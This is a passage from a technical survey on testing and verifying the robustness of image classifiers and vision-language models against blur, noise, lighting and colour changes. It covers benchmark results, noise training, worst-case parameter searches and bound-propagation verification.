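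A higher severity level did less harm than a lower one in 30% of the MMBench cases and 56% of the MMMU-Pro cases. Saxena and colleagues take this as true model behaviour because each run is repeatable, but the results still depend partly on which questions were chosen. At low severity, an average of 1.8% of MMBench answers changed from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. With 869 questions, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points on the net drop for one model, and many of the drops are smaller.

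Glass blur is a clearer case. As severity rose, the average accuracy loss fell from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points for the Qwen3-VL models and from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 points for the InternVL3.5 models. The listed parameter is the smoothing width. Glass blur software typically shuffles nearby pixels and then smooths the result, so wider smoothing may partly hide the shuffling. If so, the higher levels increase the smoothing without making the image harder for these models.

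A small drop can also mean that the model hardly needed the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore run every test once without images and divide the drop by what the image contributes:

$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{perturbed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}.$$

This differs from Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative error, despite the similar name. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B answers 31.5% of questions correctly with the image and 24.4% without it, so a blur that made the image useless would lower its accuracy by only about 7 points. On MMBench, images contribute 47 points on average, so the measured drop can be much larger.

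#### A small blur test

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two models small enough for phones and other devices. One has 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, and the other has 500 million at 16 bits. Erol applied Gaussian blur to 100 images on which both models had answered correctly. Each model then got three wrong, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7, and the test showed no difference between them.

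A hundred images are too few to draw firm conclusions. The same 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits also got three of these images wrong before any blur, and blurring didn't change its score, so the number format affected the result as much as blur did. The blur was also milder than its nominal width of 2 pixels implies, because the 5 × 5 kernel cuts off the Gaussian two pixels from the centre and reduces its actual spread to about 1.3 pixels.

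### Does training on noise help against blur and contrast?

Experiments from 2018 and 2019 show that adding random noise to training images gives inconsistent protection against blur and changes in light.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several kinds of altered image, including blurred, low-contrast and noisy ones. They tested each network on all the other kinds. The images came from 16 everyday categories, so random guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

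Each specialized network did better than people on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, this training sometimes raised accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was at chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed limits, even though the two look alike to people. Networks trained on blur or low contrast were close to chance on both kinds of noise.

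Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every distortion except one type of noise. These networks reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the omitted type, while a specialized network reached more than 70%. The uniform-noise images were also grey and had only 30% of their original contrast. A network trained on them was therefore also trained on low contrast, which limits what the experiment can show about contrast.

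Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2016 study by Vasiljevic and colleagues in which further training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types of blur.

#### Noise training by type of corruption

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of training the same network: ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise, training on worst-case attacks, and AutoAugment, a mixture of image edits tuned for clean accuracy. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast edits because both appear in the benchmark, CIFAR-10-C, which is the small-image version of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities.

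| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Attacks | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Gaussian blur | 73% | 79% | 82% | 88% |
| Defocus blur | 85% | 84% | 84% | 92% |
| Motion blur | 81% | 77% | 80% | 85% |
| Brightness | 95% | 92% | 87% | 96% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 77% | 95% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 73% | 95% |
| Average of all 15 types | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
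| mCE (ordinary network = 100%) | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

Training on noise raised accuracy by 24 points under shot noise and lowered it by 25 under contrast changes. Accuracy rose under Gaussian blur, barely changed under defocus blur and fell under motion blur. So noise training can help against blur, but a tester can't assume it will help against the blur that a particular camera produces.

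In the last two rows, attack training raises average accuracy by four points but has a worse mCE than the ordinary network. This happens because mCE divides by the ordinary network's errors, so added errors count most where that network made few. Under contrast changes, for example, noise training raised the error rate from 18% to 43%, a corruption error of 242%. A reader could not tell from either summary alone that contrast was the problem.

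The same thing happened on ImageNet with stronger noise. Accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 44.9% to 69.6%, but fell from 44.5% to 35.8% for contrast, from 57.2% to 47.4% for fog and from 69.8% to 66.9% for brightness. Average accuracy over the 12 corruption types tested rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, but without the three noise types the gain was only about a quarter of a point.

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in terms of spatial frequency. Their tests suggest that noise training makes a network rely more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb most. If frequency were the whole explanation, training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog should improve accuracy on fog. They tested this by training a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the benchmark's fog. Accuracy on the fog images fell at every severity,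 from 96% to 91% at the mildest and from 74% to 46% at the strongest.

Fog noise is correlated from pixel to pixel, so correlation alone isn't enough to imitate fog. The noise is as likely to darken a region as to lighten it, and it doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Yin and colleagues suggest another reason: photographs carry much of their useful information in broad patterns, so a network can't learn to ignore those as easily as fine detail.

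More varied training did better. AutoAugment reached 95% accuracy on contrast without using contrast edits like the benchmark's. Yin and colleagues also trained on all but one corruption at a time, at the same severity, and tested on the missing type. Accuracy was 90% for contrast and 95% for defocus blur, compared with 82% and 85% after ordinary training. For brightness it was 94%, slightly below the ordinarily trained network.

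Yin and colleagues also got 90% on unseen impulse noise, which is hard to reconcile with the 11 to 14% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for noise types left out of training. The experiments used different images and different noise, and Yin and colleagues' network had trained on several related kinds of noise, while Geirhos and colleagues' networks had trained on only one other kind. Leaving out a corruption is a fair test of unfamiliar changes only if the training set contains no similar corruption, and most of the blurs in this benchmark are similar to several others.

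### Do noise scores predict other scores?

The model with the best noise score isn't always the best under blur. Liu and colleagues compared a CLIP model and a DINO v2 model with the same architecture and size. The DINO v2 embeddings moved less under Gaussian noise, brightness changes, contrast changes and glass blur, but more under defocus blur, with an average radius of 0.146 against 0.108 on ImageNet. By this measure, a tester who couldn't retrain either model and chose by the noise result would get the better one for a dim room but the worse one for a camera that focuses badly.

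The results for vision-language models are similarly mixed. These are average drops in points on MMBench at the highest severity:

| Model family | Shot noise | Zoom blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 (one model) | 12.9 | 13.2 | 5.5 |

The two families that lost most under shot noise also lost most under zoom blur, but the gap between them and the other two shrank from about seven points to three. Under glass blur, Gemma 3 moved ahead of Molmo2. Four families are too few to estimate a correlation, and the results in the table don't justify replacing a blur test with a noise test.

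Mean corruption errors can make the link between noise results and other results look much stronger than it is, because ordinary accuracy affects all of them. With Gemma 3 as the baseline, Saxena and colleagues report 56% for noise, 59% for blur and 62% for colour and tone for the largest Qwen model, and 94%, 101% and 97% for the smallest InternVL model. Each model's three scores are close, but most of that agreement comes from accuracy on unaltered images, where the models' error rates are already 63% and 93% of Gemma's. To find out whether robustness carries over, a tester should compare the drops from clean accuracy.

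### Noise with the right correlations

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* shows more directly what the correlations contribute. In it, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the outputs of a small network's second layer rather than to the pixels. The network classifies 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of clothing.

They first ran clean and altered versions of the training images through the network and recorded how each hidden unit's output changed. They computed a covariance matrix from these changes, then froze the early layers and retrained the rest on clean images while adding noise with that covariance to the units. For comparison, they kept only the diagonal of the matrix, so that each unit's noise had the same variance as before but was independent of the other units' noise. A third version gave all units independent noise of equal variance, with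 the same total variance.

| Altered images (severity 4) | Correlated noise | Diagonal only | Equal for all units | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Brightness | 84% | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| Contrast | 49% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 70% | 62% | 59% |

Each figure is the mean accuracy of ten runs. Independent (diagonal) noise gave no protection against motion blur, while correlated noise of the same strength more than doubled the accuracy. The pattern was the same for contrast changes, but with lower accuracies. Even independent noise helped against Gaussian pixel noise.

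However, Preble and colleagues fitted the correlated noise to the same type and strength of change that they then tested, an advantage a real user would lack. When they used noise fitted to a different change, most of the benefit vanished. Noise fitted to snow also protected against brightness changes, and Gaussian and impulse noise were interchangeable, but motion blur needed its own noise. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. The experiment gives good evidence that correlations matter in one small network, but little evidence that anyone can prepare for blur without knowing what it will be like.

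### Checking simulated changes against photographs

All these experiments measured accuracy on finished pictures altered by software. A real change of light or focus happens before the camera processes the image, so its effect may differ. Someone with access to the camera can measure the difference.

The simplest way to compare a simulated change with a real one is to fix the camera in place, photograph a scene under good conditions, and photograph it again with less light, a shorter exposure or the wrong focus. The tester then simulates the same change on the good photograph and runs the classifier on both the real and simulated versions. Automatic exposure and focus must be off, or the camera will undo the change. It also helps to vary one thing at a time, because a darker photograph usually has more visible noise, and a change of focus can slightly shift or enlarge the picture.

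A classifier can have the same accuracy on both sets but fail on different scenes. Suppose it gets 160 of 200 scenes right in each set. The 40 errors in one set could fall on entirely different scenes from the 40 in the other. The simulation would then give the right average, but the engineer couldn't use it to identify which scenes are at risk.

The useful numbers are therefore $b$, the scenes that fail only in the real photograph, and $c$, those that fail only in the simulation. McNemar's test, which Erol used to compare two models on the same images, also works here:

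$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With $b = 12$ and $c = 3$, the value is $64/15 \approx 4.3$, so the real change is probably harder for this classifier than the simulated one. With $b = c = 20$, the result is not significant, even though the classifier gets one version right and the other wrong for 40 of the 200 scenes.

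## Searching for the worst setting within a family

An average over sampled settings can hide the one setting under which a classifier gets a particular image wrong. To find that setting, a tester searches over the parameters of the family:

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} L\big(f(T(x;\theta)),\, y\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the allowed range of settings, and $L$ is again the loss. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the problem this way for blur, with $\theta$ as the kernel weights. Attacking separate pixel values means choosing 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while searching over blur widths means choosing one. The best search method depends on how many numbers there are to choose.

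### Grids, random draws and gradients

Brightness shifts can be tested exhaustively. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, every shift between −0.2 and 0.2 rounds to one of 103 whole-number shifts, so 103 runs of the classifier cover them all for one image. Blur widths can't be reduced to a short list like this, so a grid of widths can miss a narrow range where the classifier fails, much as *DeepCert*'s quick search did with haze.

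When a family has only a few parameters, the choice of search method can greatly change the result. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used several methods to search a three-parameter family that combined a rotation of up to 30° with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The grid search tested 775 settings, combining 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. The gradient search started at a random setting and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

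| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw. The gradient search gave a worst-case accuracy of 63% on CIFAR-10, but the true figure was below 3%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for some images and found many low peaks, and on MNIST also large flat areas, where a gradient search gets stuck.

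A finer grid might have found more failures, but probably not many. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also searched rotations and shifts, and found accuracy only slightly lower with a grid of 7,500 settings than with a coarser one. The loss may well vary more smoothly with blur width or brightness than with rotation, but with so few parameters, a grid search takes so little compute that nobody has to rely on this.

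The row for one random setting gives average-case accuracy over the family, and the row for the grid gives worst-case accuracy. Training can raise average-case accuracy much more than worst-case accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the ImageNet training images, average-case accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but worst-case accuracy rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random settings for each image raised average-case accuracy to 73.2% and worst-case accuracy to 52.8%.

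Ten random draws work well when failures are common. If a share $p$ of the settings fools the classifier, $k$ draws find at least one failure with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Ten randomly drawn settings have an 89% chance of including one that causes an error if a fifth of all settings do, but only a 10% chance if one in a hundred does.

Gradients become useful when a family has too many parameters for a grid. The slope of the loss with respect to any parameter is

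$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is 1 for a brightness shift and $x_i - \mu$ for contrast scaling around $\mu$. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every pixel, and so for every parameter, however many there are. In a uniform brightness shift, the pixels' contributions to the sum can cancel, because brightening raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others. This may be why such a search can stall.

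Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, found the opposite of Engstrom and colleagues' result in a larger family. They searched over colour curves like those in photo-editing software, with up to 64 adjustable pieces per curve. Random search fooled the classifier on far fewer images than gradient search did, even with ten times as many trials. Adding pieces to the curves helped gradient search but made random search harder.

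For a family with perhaps five to twenty parameters, a sensible compromise is to draw many random settings and start a gradient search from each of the worst ones. If the gradient search alone finds fewer failures than random draws with the same amount of compute, it isn't working. The tester should round and clip each image's pixel values before counting it as a counterexample, because a failure that depends on fractions of a brightness level disappears when the image is saved.

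### One function for every pixel value

Brightness shifts, contrast scaling and gamma correction all apply one curve to every pixel. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general threat model. An ordinary attack adds a separate number to each pixel value. Their functional threat model allows only a single function $u$, which the attacker may choose:

$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\to\; (u(x_1), \dots, u(x_n)).$$

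Blur is not of this form, since its effect on a pixel also depends on the neighbours.

Two pixels of the same colour still match after the change, so no grain appears in flat areas. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore allow each colour channel to change by up to 0.1 (about 25/255), roughly three times the usual pixel-wise bound of 8/255, and find the result almost indistinguishable from the original. They also add a penalty when the function moves similar colours in different directions.

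The model doesn't guarantee that the changed image keeps its label. With a bound of 0.1, a function can map pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 both to 0.5, which makes a grey digit on a slightly lighter background vanish. The penalty makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A single function can still have many parameters. Laidlaw and Feizi define theirs by choosing a new colour for each point on a 25 × 25 × 25 grid of colours, which takes 46,875 numbers, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has only 3,072. Pixels with slightly different colours could change almost independently without the penalty, which keeps their changes similar.

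The search reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%, and to 3.0% when the function worked in a colour space closer to human perception. Converting images to grey first didn't help, and the accuracy of a network trained that way fell from 88.3% to 4.1%.

Training on pixel-wise attacks gave partial protection against colour changes, and a network trained this way kept 50.6% accuracy under the stronger colour search. Training against the colour search gave little protection against pixel-wise attacks. That network kept 45.8% accuracy under the colour search but only 5.7% under pixel-wise attacks. Zhao and colleagues report that pixel-wise training helped much less against their own colour curves on CIFAR-10, where the trained network kept 16.5% accuracy, compared with 7.1% for an ordinary one. Their bound applies to the curve's parameters and permits much larger changes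 to a pixel, which may explain the difference.

They also asked people which altered photographs they would rather share on social media. In 67% of the comparisons, people preferred Laidlaw and Feizi's images to those made with simple curves, although only the simple curves are ordinary photo edits. An image can look natural even if a camera wouldn't produce it, so a survey like this can't replace checking the images against what a camera would produce.

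### Blur, vignetting and lightness under attack

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups built searches for particular camera effects. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked with motion blur in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, using a method they call ABBA. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021) used vignetting in *AVA*, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used lightness curves in *ALA*. Machiraju and colleagues' method, MUFIA, used the frequency filters described earlier. The success rates are dated because they come from ResNet-50 and, for motion blur, Inception-v3, both networks from 2015, but the first three papers each ran a restricted and a freer version of the same search.

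| Effect | What the search chooses | Numbers to choose | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignetting | Settings of a lens model | 4 | 9% |
| Vignetting | A mask with its own value at each pixel | One per pixel | 97% |
| Motion blur | One movement and kernel for the whole image | 17 | 62% |
| Motion blur | Separate ones for object and background | 34 | 66% |
| Motion blur | A separate kernel for each pixel | 15 per pixel | 89% |
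| Lightness | A curve that always rises | 64 | 74% |
| Lightness | A curve that may also fall | 64 | 98% |
| Frequencies | A factor for each wave pattern in a block | 3,136 | 99% |

The papers used different photographs and limits, so their rates can be compared only within one effect. In the vignetting, blur and lightness tests, the strongest attacks that changed pixel values separately fooled classifiers on more than 98% of images.

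#### Vignetting

The restricted version multiplies each pixel by

$$V = \frac{1}{\big(1 + (R/f)^2\big)^2}\,(1 - \alpha R)\,T,$$

where $R$ is the distance from the image centre, $f$ the focal length and $\alpha$ the strength of an extra falloff. The factor $T$ accounts for camera tilt and depends on two angles. A real lens can darken a picture roughly like this. In the free version, a mask with its own value at each pixel replaces $1 - \alpha R$. A penalty keeps the mask close to the lens model near the centre, but further out it can take almost any pattern, so this is mostly a pixel attack that multiplies instead of adding.

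The 9% figure is the relevant one for someone testing a camera, and on three other networks it was between 13% and 21%. These numbers may be too low, because Tian and colleagues used 40 gradient steps from a fixed starting point, and Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient search can do badly when there are few parameters. A grid with ten values for each of the four parameters would take 10,000 runs per image, which is practical for a few hundred images.

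#### Motion blur

Guo and colleagues use a second program to separate the main object from the background. They blur each part by shifting it step by step and averaging the shifted copies, using a gradient search to choose the movement and the weight of each copy. In the least constrained version, every pixel has its own kernel of up to 15 weights, and the result looks like added noise. A photograph of 299 × 299 pixels can then have about 1.3 million weights, five times as many numbers as the image contains.

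The attack was almost as strong with one kernel for the whole image as with separate kernels for object and background. A fixed Gaussian blur fooled 35% of images and a fixed defocus blur 30%. Guo and colleagues did not search over the strength of those two blurs, so some of the difference between them and the attack comes from searching rather than from the type of blur.

Even the version with 17 numbers allows blurs that a real camera would not produce. The movement may cover 40% of the image width, or about 120 pixels. If the search uses the full distance, the 15 copies lie eight pixels apart and leave a row of faint ghosts where a real exposure would leave a continuous streak. Unequal weights are less of a problem, because a camera that moves at a varying speed also spends more time at some points.

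Guo and colleagues therefore tried a stricter version, with equal weights and one movement for the whole scene, which leaves two numbers to choose. In a driving simulator, the computed blur fooled Inception-v3 on 97.6% of the car images. When they moved the simulated camera along the same path and averaged the pictures it took, the resulting blur fooled it on 85.3%. The computed blur also fooled three other networks on 83% to 90% of the images, but the blur from the moving camera fooled them on only 10% to 15%. A camera movement that harmed one network was thus mostly harmless to the others, so each classifier needs its own search. Guo and colleagues also reproduced one such failure with a phone and a cup.

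*Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) starts from the physics of the camera instead. Sound at the right frequency can shake the sensor that controls a camera's image stabilizer, and the picture then swings back and forth as $d(t) = A\sin(\omega t)$. It moves slowest at the ends of the swing, so the kernel has most of its weight there:

$$p(d) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{A^2 - d^2}}, \qquad |d| < A.$$

The vibration, at about 26,000 cycles per second, repeats so many times during one exposure that its exact frequency doesn't affect the blur. The attack averages ten shifted copies of the image, has three parameters, and lets gradients pass through the whole simulation. It targets programs that track objects in video, but the blur model would work equally well for testing a classifier.

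#### Lightness

Huang and colleagues change only the lightness of each pixel, using a curve made of 64 straight pieces. If every piece rises, lighter areas stay lighter than darker ones, as with an ordinary tone curve. The 74% in the table is for such curves, limited to the range of lightness already in the photograph and with a penalty on flat pieces. Without the limit and the penalty, rising curves fooled 84%.

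The 98% comes from searches that each start from a random curve and allow it to fall as well as rise. Huang and colleagues argue that people accept unusual light and shade, because extra lamps can make a dark surface brighter than a light one. That is true, but a lamp brightens a particular place in the scene, whereas the curve changes all pixels of equal lightness in the same way. A falling curve is therefore a poor model of new lighting. A rising curve with 64 freely chosen slopes isn't realistic either, since camera tone curves are usually smooth.

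Huang and colleagues also tried to recreate the attacks with real lamps. They photographed 50 objects, used a 16-piece curve to compute an altered image of each, then arranged the lighting to resemble that image and photographed the object again. The network misclassified 80% of the new photographs, which shows that real lighting can cause such failures. They gave no failure rate for lighting arranged without the search, so we can't tell whether the search was needed to find these failures.

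Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of searching by comparing fixed colour filters with a search for similar styles. Two fixed Instagram filters lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8%. When a search chose the colour curves, with a penalty that pulled the result towards the same two styles, accuracy fell below 9%.

#### Frequency filters

Machiraju and colleagues search over one factor per wave pattern, so the block size sets the number of factors. For ImageNet, the blocks measure 56 × 56 pixels, so there are 3,136 factors. For CIFAR-10, the block is the entire image, so there are 1,024 factors, as many as there are brightness values. The factors need not follow the smooth pattern that a lens or motion produces, so a camera could produce few of the altered images exactly.

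The filter attack still separates classifiers that score similarly on a corruption benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, a network trained with AugMix, which mixes several random edits of each training image, scored 89.1%, and a group of compressed networks called CARD scored 92.8%. Under the attack, AugMix fell to 0% and CARD to 38.7%. On ImageNet, DeiT-B scored highest of the tested networks on common corruptions, at 67.6%, but fell to 6.7% under the attack. These drops don't measure the gap between the average and worst case within one family, because the benchmark includes noise and other damage that the filters can't produce.

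### Searches on newer models

Recent worst-case tests deal more with lighting and shadows than with blur or overall brightness. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) reports results for three earlier attacks on BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two models that answer in text. A natural-light attack lowered BLIP-2's score from 54% to 53% and InstructBLIP's from 68% to 64%, and a shadow attack had a similarly small effect. The third attack, which searches over illumination settings, lowered BLIP-2's score to 33% and InstructBLIP's to 44%. Someone who ran only one of the first two attacks would have concluded that both models cope well with changes in light.

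*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) found the same natural-light attack just as weak against four versions of CLIP, lowering their accuracy by at most three points. The paper's own attack uses a genetic algorithm to choose the position, colour and angles of a light, repeatedly varying and recombining the best settings so far. Such methods use only the model's outputs, so they also work on commercial systems whose gradients are unavailable. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) uses a related method to choose the amount, direction and blur of simulated rain.

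*When Surfaces Lie* also compares a random and a best version of its own attack, which adds wrinkles to the image. BLIP-2 scored 32% under the random version and 28% under the best one, and InstructBLIP scored 45% and 41%. This four-point gap is much smaller than the one between random and worst-case rotations on CIFAR-10. Random wrinkle settings already cause most of the drop in score.

Current evaluations of blur mostly use families small enough to search with a grid. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests driving systems with Gaussian, median and bilateral blur, and vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational motion blur. A kernel size or a few geometric settings control the strength of each blur.

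Nan and colleagues used a search to choose the kernel, then tested defences on German traffic signs. Across attacks with blur, hidden patches and distortion, a network trained on attacked images scored 33.8% on average. Cleaning the images first with a method designed for added noise gave 43.2%. A method that estimates the blur kernel or other parameters along with the clean image reached 70.8%, but using it requires knowing in advance which kind of change the attacker made.

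## Proving robustness over a whole range of settings

Even a fine grid leaves the settings between its points untested. A verifier covers them by computing with whole ranges of values instead of single ones. For each image, it proves that the label stays the same at every allowed setting, finds a counterexample, or reaches no decision because time ran out or its estimates were too rough.

### Bound propagation and splitting

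Most verifiers use bound propagation, which starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input value and calculates limits for every value in the network, layer by layer. Most image classifiers alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The calculation ends with a range for the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the whole range is above zero, no allowed input changes the label.

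Suppose a tiny network has one input $z$ between 0 and 1, two hidden units, and the margin $m$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2z-1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1-2z), \qquad m = 1.5 - h_1 - h_2.$$

Each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so the simplest bound propagation gives $m \ge 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$, which doesn't show whether $m$ stays positive. At least one of the two units is always zero, so $m$ never falls below 0.5. The computed bound is too low because it treats the units as if they varied independently.

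Splitting the range of $z$ at 0.5 solves the problem. $h_1$ is always zero for $z$ between 0 and 0.5, and $h_2$ is always zero for $z$ between 0.5 and 1, so $m \ge 0.5$ in each half and therefore over the whole range.

A better estimate can make the split unnecessary. Many tools record how each unit depends on the input by bounding its curve with one straight line above and another below. Here $h_1$ never exceeds $z$ and $h_2$ never exceeds $1-z$, so their sum never exceeds 1 and $m \ge 0.5$. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bounds like these with splitting.

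A verifier can split an input's range or split a ReLU into its two cases, "zero" and "unchanged". Splitting ranges works well when there are few inputs, since halving one range ten times gives only 1,024 pieces. When every pixel varies separately, this would produce far too many pieces, so tools usually split ReLUs instead.

### Putting the perturbation in front of the network

For a fixed image, a brightness shift turns each pixel $x_i$ into $x_i + \beta$, a weighted sum whose only variable is $\beta$. Network layers compute such sums, so a tester can add a new first layer that takes $\beta$ and outputs the shifted image. The tester then gives the verifier the combined network, whose input is one number instead of hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

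The same method works for any change that is linear in its parameter once the image is fixed:

| Change | Parameter | Weight for pixel $i$ | Constant for pixel $i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | $\beta$ | $1$ | $x_i$ |
| Contrast scaling about $\mu$ | $\gamma$ | $x_i - \mu$ | $\mu$ |
| Exposure factor | $k$ | $x_i$ | $0$ |
| Haze of colour $C$ | $h$ | $C - x_i$ | $x_i$ |

This layer keeps the correlation between pixels. For example, a unit might subtract one pixel from its neighbour when both have the value 0.2. If each pixel can vary independently by up to ±0.1, the difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. With the layer in front, both pixels are $0.2 + \beta$, and a tool that tracks their dependence on $\beta$ finds a difference of exactly zero.

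The pixel values are part of the layer, so each image needs its own version. Elboher and colleagues avoid this for brightness by keeping the pixels as extra inputs and fixing them at the image's values. Letting each of these inputs vary by ±ε adds a pixel-wise perturbation to the brightness shift. The same approach doesn't work for contrast, which multiplies the pixels by $\gamma$, because a linear layer can't multiply two varying inputs.

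Some combinations remain linear in their parameters. Contrast scaling followed by a brightness shift gives $\gamma(x_i - \mu) + \mu + \beta$, so the verifier can take $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as its two inputs. In the opposite order, the formula contains the product $\gamma\beta$ and is no longer linear. Gamma correction, $x_i^p$, is also nonlinear in its parameter $p$, so it needs more than a single linear layer.

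### Why separate pixel limits fail for blur

The first attempt to prove robustness to blur was Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks* (2022). A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which always lies between the neighbourhood's smallest and largest values. They therefore used those two values as the pixel's bounds and passed the bounds to an ordinary verifier. A successful proof covers every kernel of the chosen size whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, even if the kernel changes from pixel to pixel, as happens in real defocus.

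The limits are as tight as possible for each pixel alone, but they discard the correlation between pixels. For the row $[0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8]$ and a three-pixel kernel, they let the second and third pixels vary independently over $[0.2, 0.8]$. The verifier must then also cover the row $[0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8]$, in which the edge has become stripes. No single kernel can produce this row, because with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ the third pixel minus the second is $0.6\,b$, which is never negative, while in the striped row the difference is −0.6.

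Thin lines cause a worse problem. In a white stroke two pixels wide on black, every pixel has a black neighbour. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the lower limit is then zero everywhere, so the allowed set includes a blank image, just as an oversized pixel-wise cube does.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tested nine small networks on 50 MNIST and 100 CIFAR-10 images. In the best case, they could prove robustness for only 30% of the correctly classified images.

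Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark on camera movement that also limits each pixel separately. The camera either shifts along one axis or turns about another, so the real change has one parameter, but the benchmark converts it into lower and upper limits for 5,376 pixel values. The example ranges are 0.01 millimetres for the shift and 0.00025 degrees for the turn, far smaller than any movement an engineer would worry about.

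### Interpolated kernels

Brückner and Lomuscio put the blur in front of the network instead. They let each kernel entry be a linear function of one or more parameters $z_r$:

$$K = \sum_r z_r A_r + B,$$

where the $A_r$ and $B$ are fixed tables of numbers. A convolution multiplies pixels by kernel entries and adds the products, so the terms can be regrouped by parameter:

$$x * K = \sum_r z_r\,(x * A_r) + x * B.$$

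For a fixed image, $x * A_r$ and $x * B$ are constant, so the tester computes them once with ordinary convolution software and uses them as the weights and constants of the new layer.

Their kernels use one parameter $z$, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full perturbation). For motion blur at 45° with a 3 × 3 kernel, the two ends are

$$K(0) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & \tfrac13 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

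The centre entry falls from 1 to 1/3, so it is $1 - \tfrac23 z$. The two other entries on the diagonal rise from 0 to 1/3, so each is $\tfrac13 z$. This gives

$$K(z) = z \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}.$$

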